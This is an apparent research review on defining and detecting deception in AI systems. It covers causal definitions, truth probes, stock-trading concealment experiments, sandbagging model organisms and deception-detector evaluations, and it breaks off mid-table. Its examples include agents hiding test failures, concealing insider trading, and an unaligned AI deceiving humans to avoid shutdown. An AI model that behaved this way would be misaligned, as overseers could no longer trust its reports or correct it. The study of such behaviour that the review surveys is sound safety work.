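*Honesty Is the Best Policy* also reports that the graphical results can help reduce deception in reinforcement-learning agents and language models. The language models' goal was to be judged truthful by an evaluator, and this goal can reward a false answer if the evaluator is easy to fool. *Lies, Damned Lies, and Distributional Language Statistics* (2024) describes the work as reducing strategic deception through reinforcement learning. But according to *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* (2025), the experiments explicitly prompted the models to produce deceptive content. The result is encouraging, but it may not carry over to models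 that deceive without being instructed to.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) proposes removing a path by training an agent only on the part of its reward that doesn't pass through something it shouldn't manipulate. For the coding agent, the trainer would replace the supervisor's real decision with the one she would have made after some standard report. The agent could then increase its reward only by being accurate.

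*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compared this method with shielding, in which a checker rejects unsafe policies during training. For each proposed policy, the checker runs through every possible chance event and applies the three conditions for deception. Training starts from a policy known to be safe and switches to a better one only if the checker finds no deception in it.

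They used the war game and a guessing game. In the guessing game, the agent sees a number from 0 to 2 and sends a signal to a player who bets on the number. The agent usually gains when the bet is right, but one time in ten it gains more from a particular wrong bet.

| Training method | War game | Guessing game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive, highest reward | Deceptive, highest reward |
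| Path removed | Honest, best reward possible without deception | Not deceptive, but learned nothing |
| Shielding | Honest, best reward possible without deception | Honest, best reward possible without deception |

Removing the path failed in the guessing game because the agent could earn a reward only by influencing the other player. The method blocks teaching and honest persuasion along with deception. That is a serious drawback for a coding agent, whose reports are supposed to influence the supervisor.

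Shielding avoids this problem but requires checking every case, which would quickly become impractical in larger games. Sahbane and colleagues point out that both games last one round, can be solved by hand, and keep the target's policy fixed. The results show that the definition is exact enough to program, but not that the method would work on a language model.

Removing an incentive may not remove the harm either. Farquhar and colleagues note that an agent with no incentive to affect something may still do so as a side effect. For example, an agent rewarded for short reports might leave out failures even though it gains nothing from the supervisor's mistake.

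Engineers rarely know what payoffs a language model is pursuing, if any. Ward and colleagues therefore propose a behavioural version of the intention test, in which they guarantee an outcome and check whether the agent changes its behaviour. They prove that this gives the same answer as the original test if the agent always chooses the best policy for its circumstances and switches policies only when it gains by doing so. They argue that GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, came close enough to meeting these conditions to be worth testing.

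In one test, a user who feared a heart attack asked whether to chew aspirin, and GPT-4 told them to call for an ambulance. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. It had apparently given its first answer to get the user help. In another test, GPT-4 was told to make the user say "banana". It stopped hinting once the user said the word, but kept hinting if the user said "apple".

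The test can also give the wrong answer. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had been trying to teach the user to make explosives. The extra sentence probably just made the request look dangerous. An auditor could face the same problem after telling a coding agent that its program will ship regardless of what the agent reports. If the agent starts admitting failures, that may be because hiding them no longer serves a purpose, or because the message led it to treat the situation as a test.

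### The earlier definition by incentives

Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2022), in *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games*, had first tried to do without belief and intention. They defined an incentive to deceive in three steps, each at an equilibrium of the game:

- S has an incentive to influence a decision if the decision would have been different had S played some policy that was not its best choice.
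- S has an incentive to signal a fact to T if S has an incentive to influence T's decision, but would have none if T could see the fact.
- S has an incentive to deceive T about the fact if S has an incentive to signal it, and T acts differently from how T would have acted after seeing it.

The main example involves an AI that has an even chance of sharing a human's aims. It gains 10 if the human leaves it on and loses 10 if the human shuts it down. It also gains 1 if its behaviour suits its own aims and loses 1 if it doesn't. Both kinds of AI therefore help the human, who learns nothing about the AI's aims from this and never shuts it down. If the human could see those aims, they would shut down an unaligned AI, so an unaligned AI has an incentive to deceive.

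In another example, an AI earns a reward for accurately predicting whether a diamond is still in a vault. It gives its prediction in coordinates too precise for the human to understand, so the human has to guess. The AI gains nothing from the human's ignorance, but under the 2022 definition it still has an incentive to deceive.

In the last example, an AI in a nuclear command system has the goal of preventing any launch. It can pass on or withhold an intelligence report that it hasn't read. The human will launch only if they think an attack is probably coming. If an attack seems unlikely without the report, the human won't launch, so the AI withholds the report. If the report warned of an attack, the AI has kept the human from learning something that the AI itself didn't know.

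This broad definition allows strong guarantees. Ward and colleagues call a policy truthful if the target acts exactly as they would after seeing the fact for themselves. This is a stricter standard than saying what is true. They prove that in a two-player game where S has an incentive to signal a fact, S has an incentive to deceive exactly when its policy isn't truthful. They also prove that if S affects the target only through the target's own decision, the target does best when S is truthful.

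But the definition treats a badly designed display the same as a plot to avoid shutdown. The 2022 paper already proposed distinguishing them by intention, as many philosophers do. It also proposed judging an agent by whether it accurately signals its beliefs, so withholding an unread report would no longer count as deception.

The later definition solves the vault problem. The AI's reward doesn't depend on the human's guess, so the required path is missing and the AI can't intend the mistake. But withholding the unread report still seems to count as deception. The AI withholds it to prevent a launch, and the human wrongly acts as though no attack is coming. The AI would withhold the report whatever it contained, so it doesn't count as believing that there is no attack. To exclude this case, the definition would have to require S to believe that φ is false, but that would also exclude an agent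 that vouches for tests it never ran.

Adding intention also means the guarantee covers fewer cases. Suppose an agent reports ten passes out of habit because training rewarded cheerful reports. Like the AI with the vault, it misleads the supervisor without needing her to be wrong. An engineer checking for harm would want to catch this, so the 2022 definition may still be better for safety checks.

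### Where the definition falls short

Applying the definition requires the right causal diagram. *Agent Incentives* (2021), an earlier work on such diagrams, points out that designers often know part of the diagram because they choose the agent's objective. With a trained language model, though, nobody can confidently draw the most important arrow, which runs from the supervisor's decision to whatever the model is pursuing. These diagrams are also poor at showing relationships that change, such as a supervisor gradually losing trust in the agent.

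Defining belief by action causes trouble when a belief doesn't affect what someone does. Suppose a deadline forces the supervisor to ship regardless of the test results. She may be completely convinced by a false report of ten passes, but she would have shipped even if she had seen the failures. Under the definition, she then has no belief about the tests, so the agent hasn't deceived her. Ward and colleagues accept that beliefs and intentions may not be identifiable from behaviour.

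The opposite error is also possible. Suppose nobody has run the tests, and both the agent and the supervisor know it. The agent truthfully mentions an urgent deadline to persuade her to ship, as it would have done whatever the tests showed. She takes the risk and ships the program, though she would have held it back if she had seen a test fail. If two tests would have failed, all three conditions hold and the agent counts as having deceived her, even though she only took a gamble. Ward and colleagues suggest that a continuous measure of belief might be more precise than a yes-or-no one, and it would help here by recording that she was unsure.

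Intention also depends on which alternatives the analyst considers. The coding agent earned 2.9 on average by always reporting ten passes, and would have earned 3 by reporting honestly if shipping were guaranteed. If it said nothing, it would get no credit for accuracy and would earn only 2, even with shipping guaranteed. Relative to silence, the agent doesn't intend the program to ship, because the program would also have shipped if the agent had said nothing. An auditor could therefore clear a deceptive agent by leaving honest reporting off the list of alternatives.

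### How later work has changed the definition

Later researchers have mostly kept parts of the definition. The survey *AI Deception* drops intention and keeps the emphasis on causal effects. *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies* uses consistency to separate deception from error, on the view that a mistaken model is consistently wrong and a deceptive one isn't. It also asks each question in a direct and a logically reversed form to cancel out any general leaning in the model's answers. Ward's definition doesn't require inconsistency, so an agent that reports ten passes every time could still meet it.

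*Ethical Implications of Training Deceptive AI*, from April 2026, uses the definition to decide which research needs special safeguards. Its scheme covers only projects whose systems meet the three conditions, and assigns each project one of four risk levels. One advantage of the definition is that it doesn't require false statements. In the researchers' own project, a game character misled other AI agents mostly through true statements and selective framing, with misdirection making up 95.8% of its deception.

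The paper also uses the definition to separate deception from persuasion, since a persuader, unlike a deceiver, acts as though the claim is true. It treats an algorithm as intending an outcome if causing that outcome was the reason for building the algorithm that way. This test suits a game character built to mislead. It works less well for a language model that learned to deceive in training, although the paper treats such models as a major concern.

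The paper's version for algorithms also changes the condition about the deceiver's belief, by adding that the algorithm's behaviour "would differ if φ were actually true". But the signaller in the war game defends whether it is strong or weak, so its behaviour would not differ. Under the added test, the signaller would not count as deceptive, even though Ward and colleagues use it to illustrate deception. A coding agent that reports ten passes every time would not count either.

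## Do language models have the beliefs and intentions that the definitions require?

Most definitions of deception apply only to something that has beliefs and intentions. Ward and colleagues made the belief condition easier to meet by treating belief as acceptance, so that an agent believes whatever it acts on. Many philosophers think belief requires more than that, and some doubt that a language model can believe anything.

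### Two views of belief

Philosophers disagree about what belief is, even in people. Thormann's 2026 draft, *Defining Strategic AI Deception Through Generalized Propositional Attitudes*, describes two main views. Representationalists hold that to believe something is to have an inner state that represents it and has a certain function, such as tracking the truth. Interpretationists hold that someone believes something if attributing that belief to them, along with suitable desires, best explains what we observe about them.

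Suppose a coding agent sees two of ten tests fail, tries to repair the code, and then reports that all ten pass. An interpretationist can say that the agent believes two tests failed, because that belief explains the attempted repair. A representationalist would want to find a state inside the model that stands for the failures and guided the attempt.

Interpretation is convenient, but models sometimes behave too inconsistently to fit any one set of beliefs. It also has rivals. A model may only be repeating patterns from its training data, or the beliefs may belong to a character it is playing, a view whose predictions are unclear according to Berger and Dung (2026), in *Mask or Mind?*

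Some sceptics argue that a language model can't believe anything because it only predicts the next word. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, reply that this confuses what a system was trained to do with how it does it. Evolution selected people for having descendants, yet they came to track the truth about many things. Tracking the truth might also help a model predict words, but only experiments can show whether it does.

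Herrmann and Levinstein prefer to look for beliefs inside the model. We can learn which of two claims a person thinks more likely by offering them a dollar if one is true or a dollar if the other is, and seeing which bet they choose. A model can't collect the dollar and may not want it. Herrmann and Levinstein also thought that models did too little besides produce text for anyone to infer stable beliefs from their behaviour. That argument is weaker now that coding agents carry out long tasks. But engineers who have a model's weights can still read and change every number inside it and repeatedly restart it from the same state, which nobody can do with a person.

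### Four criteria for a belief-like state

Researchers usually look inside a model with a probe. They feed the model true and false statements, record its internal activations, and train a small classifier to tell from the activations alone which statements were true. Herrmann and Levinstein propose four criteria for deciding whether a probe has found something like a belief. An internal state can meet each criterion to a greater or lesser degree.

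| Criterion | What it requires |
|---|---|
| Accuracy | The state is mostly right about things the model ought to know |
| Coherence | A statement and its negation get opposite values, and rewording a statement doesn't change its value |
| Uniformity | The same way of reading the state works across different subjects |
| Use | The model relies on the state when it works out what to say |

A probe's high accuracy can be misleading. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) rebuilt an early probe by Amos Azaria and Tom Mitchell, using Meta's LLaMA 30b model. The rebuilt probes correctly classified 81% to 83% of scientific facts, a subject they hadn't been trained on. On negated versions, such as "The earth doesn't orbit the sun", they scored between 37% and 41%, worse than guessing. A probe unaffected by the word "not" would have scored a little under 20%,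 so the rebuilt probes were responding to negation, but not nearly enough. Training new probes on the original facts and on negated statements about companies raised the score on negated facts only to between 53% and 60%.

The probes had apparently learned some feature that correlates with truth in simple sentences. Many features could fit, such as being easy to verify online or being believed by most Westerners. Researchers can add negations to their training data, but separating truth from every other such feature is harder because it requires statements whose truth is already settled.

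One can test a model's coherence without knowing the truth. Nobody knows whether the Milky Way has an even number of stars, but a coherent model shouldn't be confident both that it does and that it doesn't. Collin Burns and colleagues built a probe on this idea. It also performed poorly on negation, and Herrmann and Levinstein think this is because many features besides belief are coherent in this sense.

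The evidence on uniformity is mildly negative. Samuel Marks and Max Tegmark looked for a direction in a model's activation space that separates true statements from false ones, and found that it sometimes differed between closely related groups of statements, such as sentences about cities and their negations. A model could still track the truth piecemeal, but a probe that worked on one subject might then fail on another. Herrmann and Levinstein expect better techniques to help.

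Researchers test whether a model uses an internal state by changing the state and seeing whether the output changes. In experiments Thormann describes, researchers edited the activations that seemed to encode the location of Seattle's Space Needle, and the model then placed the tower in Paris. They found those activations by a different method from truth probes, so the result doesn't show that models use the states that truth probes find. Shkolnikov cites more direct evidence, reported by Mendozza and Søgaard in 2026, that changing truth-sensitive states affects what a model does.

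Current models therefore seem to partly meet the criteria, which is enough to make it a reasonable hypothesis that they have beliefs. But Cooney (2026) concludes in *Did you lie?* that existing lie detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

The test-report case is easier than most, because we can tell from the log what the agent ought to believe. An engineer could look for a state that represents "two tests failed", change it to "all ten passed", and watch what the agent does next. If it stops trying to repair the program, it was using that state. The report would be less informative, because an agent that had been lying would still report ten passes, though it would now believe them.

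### Is there evidence of intention?

We can't tell from an agent's beliefs alone what it will do with them. Herrmann and Levinstein point out that accurate beliefs are useful both to a model that wants to inform people and to one that wants to deceive them.

There is less evidence about intention. In the experiment that Thormann considers most relevant, Yang and colleagues told models to answer honestly or lie about true or false statements. All four combinations produced distinguishable activations. When models that could lie did so, their final layers represented true statements much as they represented false ones when answering honestly, and vice versa. Replacing these activations with ones from honest runs made the answers honest again.

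This suggests that a model stores the facts separately from whatever makes it lie about them. But the models had been instructed to lie, and the experiment doesn't show that they were trying to give anyone a false belief. Other researchers have found that models represent what characters in a story believe. Thormann suggests looking for a similar representation of how the model's own answer affects its reader, then disrupting it to see whether the model becomes worse at deceiving.

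*A problem to solve before building a deception detector* warns that a model's intention to deceive may not exist in a form that anyone can find. The intention might correspond to a single internal variable, or, as a co-author suggests in the comments, intentions might belong to the model as a whole. In the second case, it would be a mistake to look for the part that contains them.

### Behavioural definitions

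Some philosophers avoid these problems by defining AI deception without referring to the AI's beliefs. Tarsney (2024), in *Deception and Manipulation in Generative AI*, calls a statement deceptive about a question if it tends to move people's beliefs further from those they would endorse under "semi-ideal" conditions. Under these conditions, a person has seen all the relevant information available to humanity and has had enough time to think about it.

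Suppose the supervisor's credence that all ten tests pass is 0.8, and a reassuring report raises it to 0.94. If she had read the log, her credence would have fallen to nearly zero, so the report is deceptive. "The eight core tests pass" is also deceptive if it has the same effect. Some exaggerations are deceptive too: if she starts at 0.5 and would have settled on 0.7 after seeing the evidence, a report that takes her to 0.95 leaves her further from 0.7 than she began.

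Tarsney compares what people believe with what they would believe if they were better informed, because comparing their beliefs with the truth, or with what the evidence supports, would permit well-meant deception. Under either of those standards, an AI could conceal evidence of vaccine side effects to persuade people of the justified belief that vaccines are generally safe. Researchers could in principle apply Tarsney's standard by recording what people believe before reading the AI's output, after reading it, and after a proper investigation. Tarsney estimates that this would take thousands of hours of human work for a single model.

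*ASSERT* takes a less demanding approach and checks an AI's claims against a fixed set of documents, tool outputs and other records. This works well for coding agents because they leave logs, but an auditor still has to find out what readers conclude from the claims.

*A Two-Step, Multidimensional Account of Deception in Language Models* (Dung, 2025) begins with a minimal definition. Something is capable of deception if it can cause false beliefs, or prevent true ones, and does so because those false beliefs serve its goals. A system has goals, in Dung's sense, if describing it that way helps us explain or predict its behaviour. By this definition, an opossum that plays dead is capable of deception. Dung then describes deceivers along several dimensions, including how skilful they are, how much they know about their situation, and whether they explicitly represent what they are doing.

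### Do these definitions confuse deception with error?

Thormann objects that behavioural definitions count some honest mistakes as deception. In one example, Mary's phone shows the wrong date, so she thinks it is Tuesday and tells John to hurry to their Tuesday seminar. John makes fun of her, and she shows him the phone because she hates being belittled. He believes her. Her behaviour causes a false belief and serves her goal of not being mocked, but she hasn't deceived him.

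A language model could do the same. Suppose a model has learned from internet forums that there is a seahorse emoji, although there isn't one. It tells a user that the emoji exists and, when asked for a source, links to a forum. The user would have rejected this belief after a proper investigation, so the statement is deceptive by Tarsney's standard. If the model also has the goal of pleasing users, and convincing them serves that goal, its behaviour fits Dung's definition too.

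Arguing that Mary gains from John's belief whether or not it is false does not rescue Dung's definition, because most liars are in the same position. An agent that hides two failures gains from the supervisor's belief that the program works, and would gain just as much if the belief were true. The agent differs from Mary because it knows the belief is false.

The objection is fair, although neither philosopher was trying to define strategic deception. Dung agrees that beliefs matter more than goals in systems that have them. Tarsney wants a strict standard for AI output because a system that can persuade its operators to connect it to other computers is dangerous whatever happens inside it. For that purpose, it may be right to include the seahorse example. A developer would still need to know whether the model was mistaken or misleading, since better information would correct a mistaken model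 but might only help a misleading one deceive.

### Beliefs for thermostats

Thormann's alternative keeps the structure of the traditional definition but replaces belief and desire with simpler states, called g-beliefs and g-desires (the "g" is for "generalised"). Any states count if they meet two conditions:

- A g-belief that *p* and a g-desire that *q* together have the function of causing behaviour that tends to bring about *q* if *p* is true.
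- Either state can vary while the other stays the same, and the behaviour then varies too.

As in Artiga and Paternotte's account, a state's function is the effect that explains why it exists.

A thermostat meets both conditions. It g-believes that the room is at 17 degrees and g-desires that it be at 20, so it turns on the heating. Changing either the reading or the target can change what it does. A table doesn't qualify, because its four legs have the function of keeping it stable but it can't remove one in response to a different goal. An alarm call that always makes animals flee doesn't qualify either, because the information and the response can't vary separately.

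This standard may be too low, because if a thermostat has g-beliefs, finding them in a language model seems hardly worth reporting. Thormann accepts that g-beliefs don't require a mind or consciousness, and that they can be less accurate and coherent than Herrmann and Levinstein's criteria require. For example, a chatbot trained to please might have the useful but false g-belief that all its users' ideas are brilliant.

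Thormann's answer is that strategic deception requires g-beliefs about particular things. An agent strategically deceives a target about *p* if:

1. Its behaviour gives the target a false g-belief that *p*, or keeps the target from the true one.
2. The agent g-believes that *p* is false.
3. It behaves this way because it g-desires that the target g-believe *p*, and g-believes that this behaviour will bring that about.

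A thermostat can represent only temperatures, so it can't meet the last condition. An agent that reports ten passes out of habit doesn't meet it either, and an agent that misreads its log fails the second condition. The definition does cover silence that keeps the supervisor from discovering the failures.

A fairly simple program could still qualify as a deceiver. It might predict what a supervisor would conclude from each of five possible reports, then send the one whose predicted conclusion is closest to a target set by its owner. The label seems reasonable even if the program has no mind, because it would switch to another report if the supervisor stopped believing the first.

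Like the traditional definition, this one can miss an agent that says tests passed when it never ran them, even if the agent chose its words to make the supervisor believe the claim.

### Four mistaken inferences

Shkolnikov starts from the experiments and asks what we can infer from a deceptive-looking output about the mechanism behind it. In Shkolnikov's example, a system flips one coin to decide whether to commit insider trading and another to decide whether to hide it. With fair coins, it does both, and so looks deceptive, a quarter of the time. If one coin favoured trading and the other favoured hiding, each 90% of the time, the system would look deceptive 81% of the time, but it would be no more intent on deceiving anyone.

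Shkolnikov names four mistakes that researchers make when they move from output to mechanism.

| Mistake | What it consists of | Example with a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Deferred commitment | Taking a later account of a choice or reason as proof that it existed earlier | Asked why it hid the failures, the agent gives a reason that it has only just made up |
| Selection misattribution | Assuming that the model favoured the answer it gave | The agent gave "two failed" a higher probability, but chance selected "all passed" |
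| Utility misattribution | Assuming that a model favours a falsehood because misleading someone pays | The agent favours "all passed" even when this gains it nothing |
| Emergence misattribution | Assuming that the model came up with the deceptive strategy itself | Its instructions told it to leave out failures |

Shkolnikov tested for each mistake on two models with public weights, Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B.

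### The guessing game and the equipment log

In the guessing game, Shkolnikov showed the model ten numbered options and told it to choose one secretly and reply only "DONE". The text up to that point was the same in every run, so the model was in the same state each time and can't have held different secrets in different runs. When Shkolnikov later asked which option it had chosen, its answers were spread across all ten. When the instructions instead gave it option 8 as its secret choice, it put about 99.9% of its probability on that option.

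Other researchers had asked models about their secret choice several times during a game and interpreted the changing answers as drifting beliefs. Shkolnikov reproduced the drift when the model had no secret to remember, but found almost none when it had one. Once a randomly chosen answer was in the transcript, the model stuck to it in about 99% of cases and gave reasons for it.

The result has limits, because Shkolnikov's software supplied the reply "DONE" and the models could not first write down a choice in private reasoning. A coding agent also has its log in its context, much like the models given option 8, so it can often report accurately on what it did, but its account of why it did it deserves more suspicion.

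Shkolnikov makes a similar criticism of *Beyond Prompt-Induced Lies*, which asks models whether a chain of links connects two people, then asks an easier version of the question to find out what they believed. The second answer shows what a model favours after the easier question, but the model may not have worked this out when it gave its first answer. Models also made more errors on some kinds of chain than on others, but Shkolnikov points out that this could reflect ability rather than a wish to mislead.

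A language model assigns a probability to each possible next word, and software then picks one, usually with some randomness. To test this selection step, Shkolnikov gave Gemma and Qwen an equipment log and asked yes-or-no questions about how many entries met some description. The software left the false answer possible in 123 of 480 cases for Gemma and 31 of 480 for Qwen. In those cases, about one answer in five was false. Over all 480 cases, roughly 5% of Gemma's answers and 1% of Qwen's were false.

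Chance is therefore a plausible explanation for an occasional false "yes" but a poor one for a long report that hides the same failures in several places, unless an unlucky word near the beginning led the model to make the rest of the report consistent with it.

### The stock-trading experiment

The strongest evidence for a deceptive mechanism comes from an altered version of a well-known test by Scheurer and colleagues. The model plays Alpha, an automated trader that has received a secret tip about a merger and bought shares. Its manager, Amy, then asks whether it knew about the merger beforehand. Shkolnikov measured the model's preference for concealment as

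*q* = P(deceptive answer) / [P(deceptive answer) + P(truthful answer)].

In one comparison, nothing Alpha said could affect its profits. Even so, Gemma's preference for concealment was 33 percentage points higher, and Qwen's was 13 points higher, when Amy didn't already know about the tip than when she did. Neither chance nor a fixed habit would produce this difference, so the models were responding to whether Amy could be misled, or to something closely tied to it.

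The effect depended heavily on how Shkolnikov worded the question. It was 59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen with positive wording, but only 8 and 1 with negative wording. A simpler explanation for some of the effect is that the sentence stating that Amy knows about the tip also repeats that Alpha received it, which may have reminded the model of the right answer. A follow-up experiment that varied what Amy knew was inconclusive.

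The evidence that the models were pursuing a goal is weaker. If they were, telling Alpha to maximise returns should have increased concealment when concealment protected its gains and reduced it when concealment lost them. Instead, concealment rose in both situations, by 12 and 3 points for Gemma and by 9 and 4 points for Qwen. The instruction may have made the models act like a stereotypical greedy trader without working out what would earn the most. But the models didn't reliably pass Shkolnikov's checks on whether they understood the payoffs, so this comparison can't establish whether they were pursuing a goal.

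Shkolnikov also told the models that Alpha was fictional and that they would receive a separate score for their own performance. That score affected concealment by about 6 points for Gemma and 11 for Qwen, while Alpha's profits affected it by 1 and 3 points. However, both goals came from the prompt.

In the last experiment, Shkolnikov tested where the strategy came from. The models received a goal and a reason to conceal the tip, either alone or with an instruction to present the trade as the result of public analysis. The instruction raised the preference for concealment by 48 points for Gemma and 24 for Qwen. When the models could reason first, and Shkolnikov cut off each piece of reasoning before it stated an answer, the increases were about 36 and 29 points. Shkolnikov hadn't registered this experiment in advance, and it is unsurprising that telling a model to hide something works better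 than only giving it a motive.

Shkolnikov concludes that no existing experiment shows a deceptive goal that belongs to the model itself. This matters for whether models have agency, but less for whether they deceive, since a child who learns to lie from an older brother is still lying. For a developer, where the strategy came from mainly affects how to fix it, because rewriting a prompt is easier than undoing something a model learned in training.

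### The lesson from ape language

Researchers have been too quick to attribute human abilities to other animals in the past. *Lessons from a Chimp* (Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues, 2025) compares research on AI "scheming", meaning the covert and strategic pursuit of misaligned goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes language. The chimpanzee Washoe learned 132 signs and signed "water bird" on first seeing a swan. Researchers collected such stories without asking how often apt combinations would occur by chance.

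The psychologist Herb Terrace had high hopes for his chimpanzee, Nim Chimpsky, until he recorded and counted Nim's signs. The trainers had been prompting Nim without realising it. Nim's longest "sentence", 16 signs begging for an orange, had little or no grammar. Terrace suggested that apes just produced signs until they got what they wanted.

Summerfield and colleagues at AISI see the same faults in studies of scheming: reliance on anecdotes, missing control conditions, unclear theory and exaggerated interpretation. In a study of models that cheated at chess, for example, the definition of a hack included unexpected moves, which may just have been bad ones. Other studies give a model two conflicting goals in a sinister story and treat its wavering as a sign of danger. Summerfield and colleagues suggest telling a model to recommend one dessert while also telling it that another is better.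 If it wavers there too, the wavering in the original studies looked dangerous mostly because of the story.

They also argue that a claim of deception needs evidence that the model privately kept an accurate representation of the facts while it misled someone. This rules out Mary and the seahorse. Their wording also requires false information, which would exclude misleading truths such as "the eight core tests pass", but requiring a private representation makes just as much sense for those. If the agent in the test-report case kept repairing the two failed tests while reporting ten passes, that would be fairly good evidence of such a representation.

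Summerfield and colleagues expect people who study scheming to reply, among other things, that the models' written reasoning shows what they are doing. In the original stock-trading test, a model wrote that it couldn't admit to using inside information and then wrote a report that hid this. Summerfield and colleagues accept that this is suggestive, but warn that written reasoning may only partly reflect how a model reaches its answer. Such reasoning is still better evidence than an explanation given afterwards, because the model writes it before the report and it can influence the report.

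Another reply is that one example is enough to show that a model can do something dangerous. Summerfield and colleagues compare such an example to a tennis player wrongly calling a ball out. One call doesn't show whether the player is cheating, so they argue that researchers need to know how often the behaviour recurs and under what conditions. They concede that models, unlike apes, improve every few months, and that some findings are worth publishing before every control is in place.

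Thormann quotes a harder objection from Adam Jermyn in 2022. Once models are good enough at deceiving, behavioural experiments can't be trusted whatever they show, because a skilled deceiver would behave well in them. More careful behavioural experiments wouldn't solve this problem, so there is strong reason to keep looking inside models despite the failures of early probes.

Summerfield and colleagues argue that the importance of a question shouldn't change how we judge the evidence, even if the stakes seem too high to wait for good evidence. But importance can reasonably change what we do. A company that thinks there is a one in ten chance that its agent is hiding failures on purpose can revoke the agent's permission to release software without claiming that the agent is scheming.

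## How well can deception be detected without an agreed theory?

To test a deception detector, engineers need replies they already know to be deceptive or honest. In November 2025, Lewis Smith, Bilal Chughtai and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind argued in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* that the lack of such examples was the main obstacle to progress in the field. Several teams have since built better test sets and detectors. Some results are impressive, but the teams still disagree about which replies are lies.

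### Levels of deception

Smith and colleagues care most about strategic deception, because a model that misleads people on purpose might also behave well whenever it recognises a test. Developers can usually measure other misleading habits, such as flattery, by observing the model's behaviour, and then train them away. Smith and colleagues adapt a scale from Mitchell and Thompson's 1986 book on animal deception to separate these cases. The last column applies the scale to coding agents.

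| Level | What the deceiver does | Example | A coding agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Passive | Misleads by its fixed form, and can't stop | A stick insect looks like a twig | Its report template prints a green tick beside every test |
| Conditioned | Responds to a cue, by instinct or training | An opossum plays dead when threatened | It has learned to end every job with "all tests pass" |
| Tactical | Acts because of the effect on someone's beliefs | A poker player bluffs so that an opponent will fold | It reports ten passes because it expects the supervisor to ship |

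Passive deception is easy to recognise, but the other two levels can look identical. A dog whines at the door, its owner thinks it needs the toilet and lets it out, and it runs off to play. The dog may be exploiting the owner's belief, or it may only have learned that whining gets the door opened. If it keeps whining when the owner is plainly sceptical, it is probably acting from habit.

A habit and a plan may have little in common inside a model, so a detector could catch every plan and miss every habit, or the reverse. If a test set mixes the two, overall accuracy won't show which happened.

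### Three ways to get a label wrong

A learned habit can look like strategic deception. In one experiment that Smith and colleagues discuss, researchers trained a model to summarise loan applications for a second copy of itself, which made the decisions. The training rewarded decisions that favoured certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any summary that mentioned nationality. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, so the bias survived without being penalised. Smith and colleagues think it is more likely that the model picked up a habit of criticising some applicants than that it planned this, because the training task was so narrow, but finding out would take a separate investigation.

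Role-play causes a different problem. One scenario in the MASK benchmark casts the model as a secret service agent guarding classified documents, and the President asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro began its reply "I snap to attention, my posture ramrod straight", then assured the President that everything was secure. MASK labels this as dishonest. But Gemini seems to have been writing a story, and novelists don't deceive their readers when their characters lie. When Smith and colleagues asked Gemini who was most likely to have written such prompts, it often suggested an AI safety researcher, an answer it seldom gave for prompts from real users. The question itself may have suggested a test, although Gemini wrote the stage directions before anyone asked it. The stock-trading test has the same weakness, because the model is playing a trader.

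A prompt can also change what a model believes. Smith and colleagues told Gemini that it was Qwen, a different company's model. When asked about its identity, Gemini said it was Qwen, and they found it very hard to make it say anything else. A researcher who knows that the model is Gemini might label this a lie, but Smith and colleagues think Gemini had accepted what it was told. When they told it to "pretend" to be Qwen, the effect disappeared. After the MASK scenarios, Gemini almost always gave its real identity once it was told that it could stop role-playing. Small changes in wording may therefore determine whether a reply is a lie, a performance or an honest mistake.

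All three problems come from trying to infer beliefs and goals from behaviour when neither is known. Biologists can usually assume that an animal wants to eat, escape, fight or mate, and infer its beliefs from that, but nobody can make assumptions about a language model's goals as safely.

### Five ways around the problem

Smith and colleagues considered five ways to avoid these difficulties and concluded that each was useful but none was enough.

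| Workaround | Why it might help | What it leaves unsolved |
|---|---|---|
| Look for statements the model believes to be false, and ignore intent | Such statements are easier to produce and label | Researchers still need to know what the model believes, and whether fiction counts |
| Take labels from the model's written reasoning | A stated plan to deceive is hard to dispute | Any deception that the model doesn't write down gets the label "honest" |
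| Train models to deceive | It supplies plenty of examples | Training may produce a reflex, or change the belief along with the words |
| Study models in realistic work | Their actions can reveal their beliefs | Each case has many possible explanations, and few may be strategic |
| Hope that detectors trained on simple lies will also catch strategic ones | Such leaps have often worked in machine learning | Without strategic examples, nobody can check |

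Written reasoning was the strongest of these sources when they wrote, because the most sophisticated deception then known depended on it. It is less reliable now. *Telling FIBS* (October 2026) notes that models have become more capable without written reasoning, and that developers have several times accidentally put pressure on that reasoning during training. Also, if every deceptive example contains a written plan, a detector can score perfectly just by recognising written plans, and nobody will notice that it can't detect deception without one.

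Smith and colleagues were most hopeful about realistic work, especially work by agents that cheat on their tasks. Even if most of that cheating turns out to be reflexive, developers would like to catch it.

### Do trained liars believe what they deny?

In June 2026, Cooney, Africa and Irving of AISI tried to fix the third workaround. They surveyed seven families of model organisms, which are models deliberately trained to misbehave so that researchers can study them. They found little evidence that most of these believed the opposite of what they said. One family hides its abilities, and its creators had written that the models "probably don't conceptualise themselves as sandbagging". If so, a detector that does not flag them may be working correctly.

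Cooney and colleagues therefore trained 13 organisms, covering seven hidden behaviours on two versions of Qwen. In one behaviour, the model pretends to be bad at maths when the question is in English. In another, it believes the user is female but denies knowing the user's gender. To make each organism, they wrote a prompt describing the behaviour, collected the model's answers and reasoning under that prompt, had another model tidy them, and then trained the organism on the results without the prompt.

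To check for beliefs, they kept only replies whose written reasoning mentioned the hidden fact. They also set tasks that depended on the belief without asking about it. For example, a French translation of "I went to the bakery" has to mark the speaker's gender, and the organism chose the feminine form. On new tasks of this kind, the gender organisms acted on their trained belief 60% of the time in the older version of Qwen and 78% in the newer one. The maths organisms reasoned about underperforming on 94% of new maths questions.

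Cooney and colleagues then tested four detectors. In one, GPT-5.5 Pro acted as a judge and read the whole transcript, including the reasoning. The table shows the other three. The figures are medians of balanced accuracy, which is the average of a detector's accuracy on lies and its accuracy on honest replies, so guessing scores 50%.

| Detector | What it reads | Lies on instruction | Lies from training |
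|---|---|---|---|
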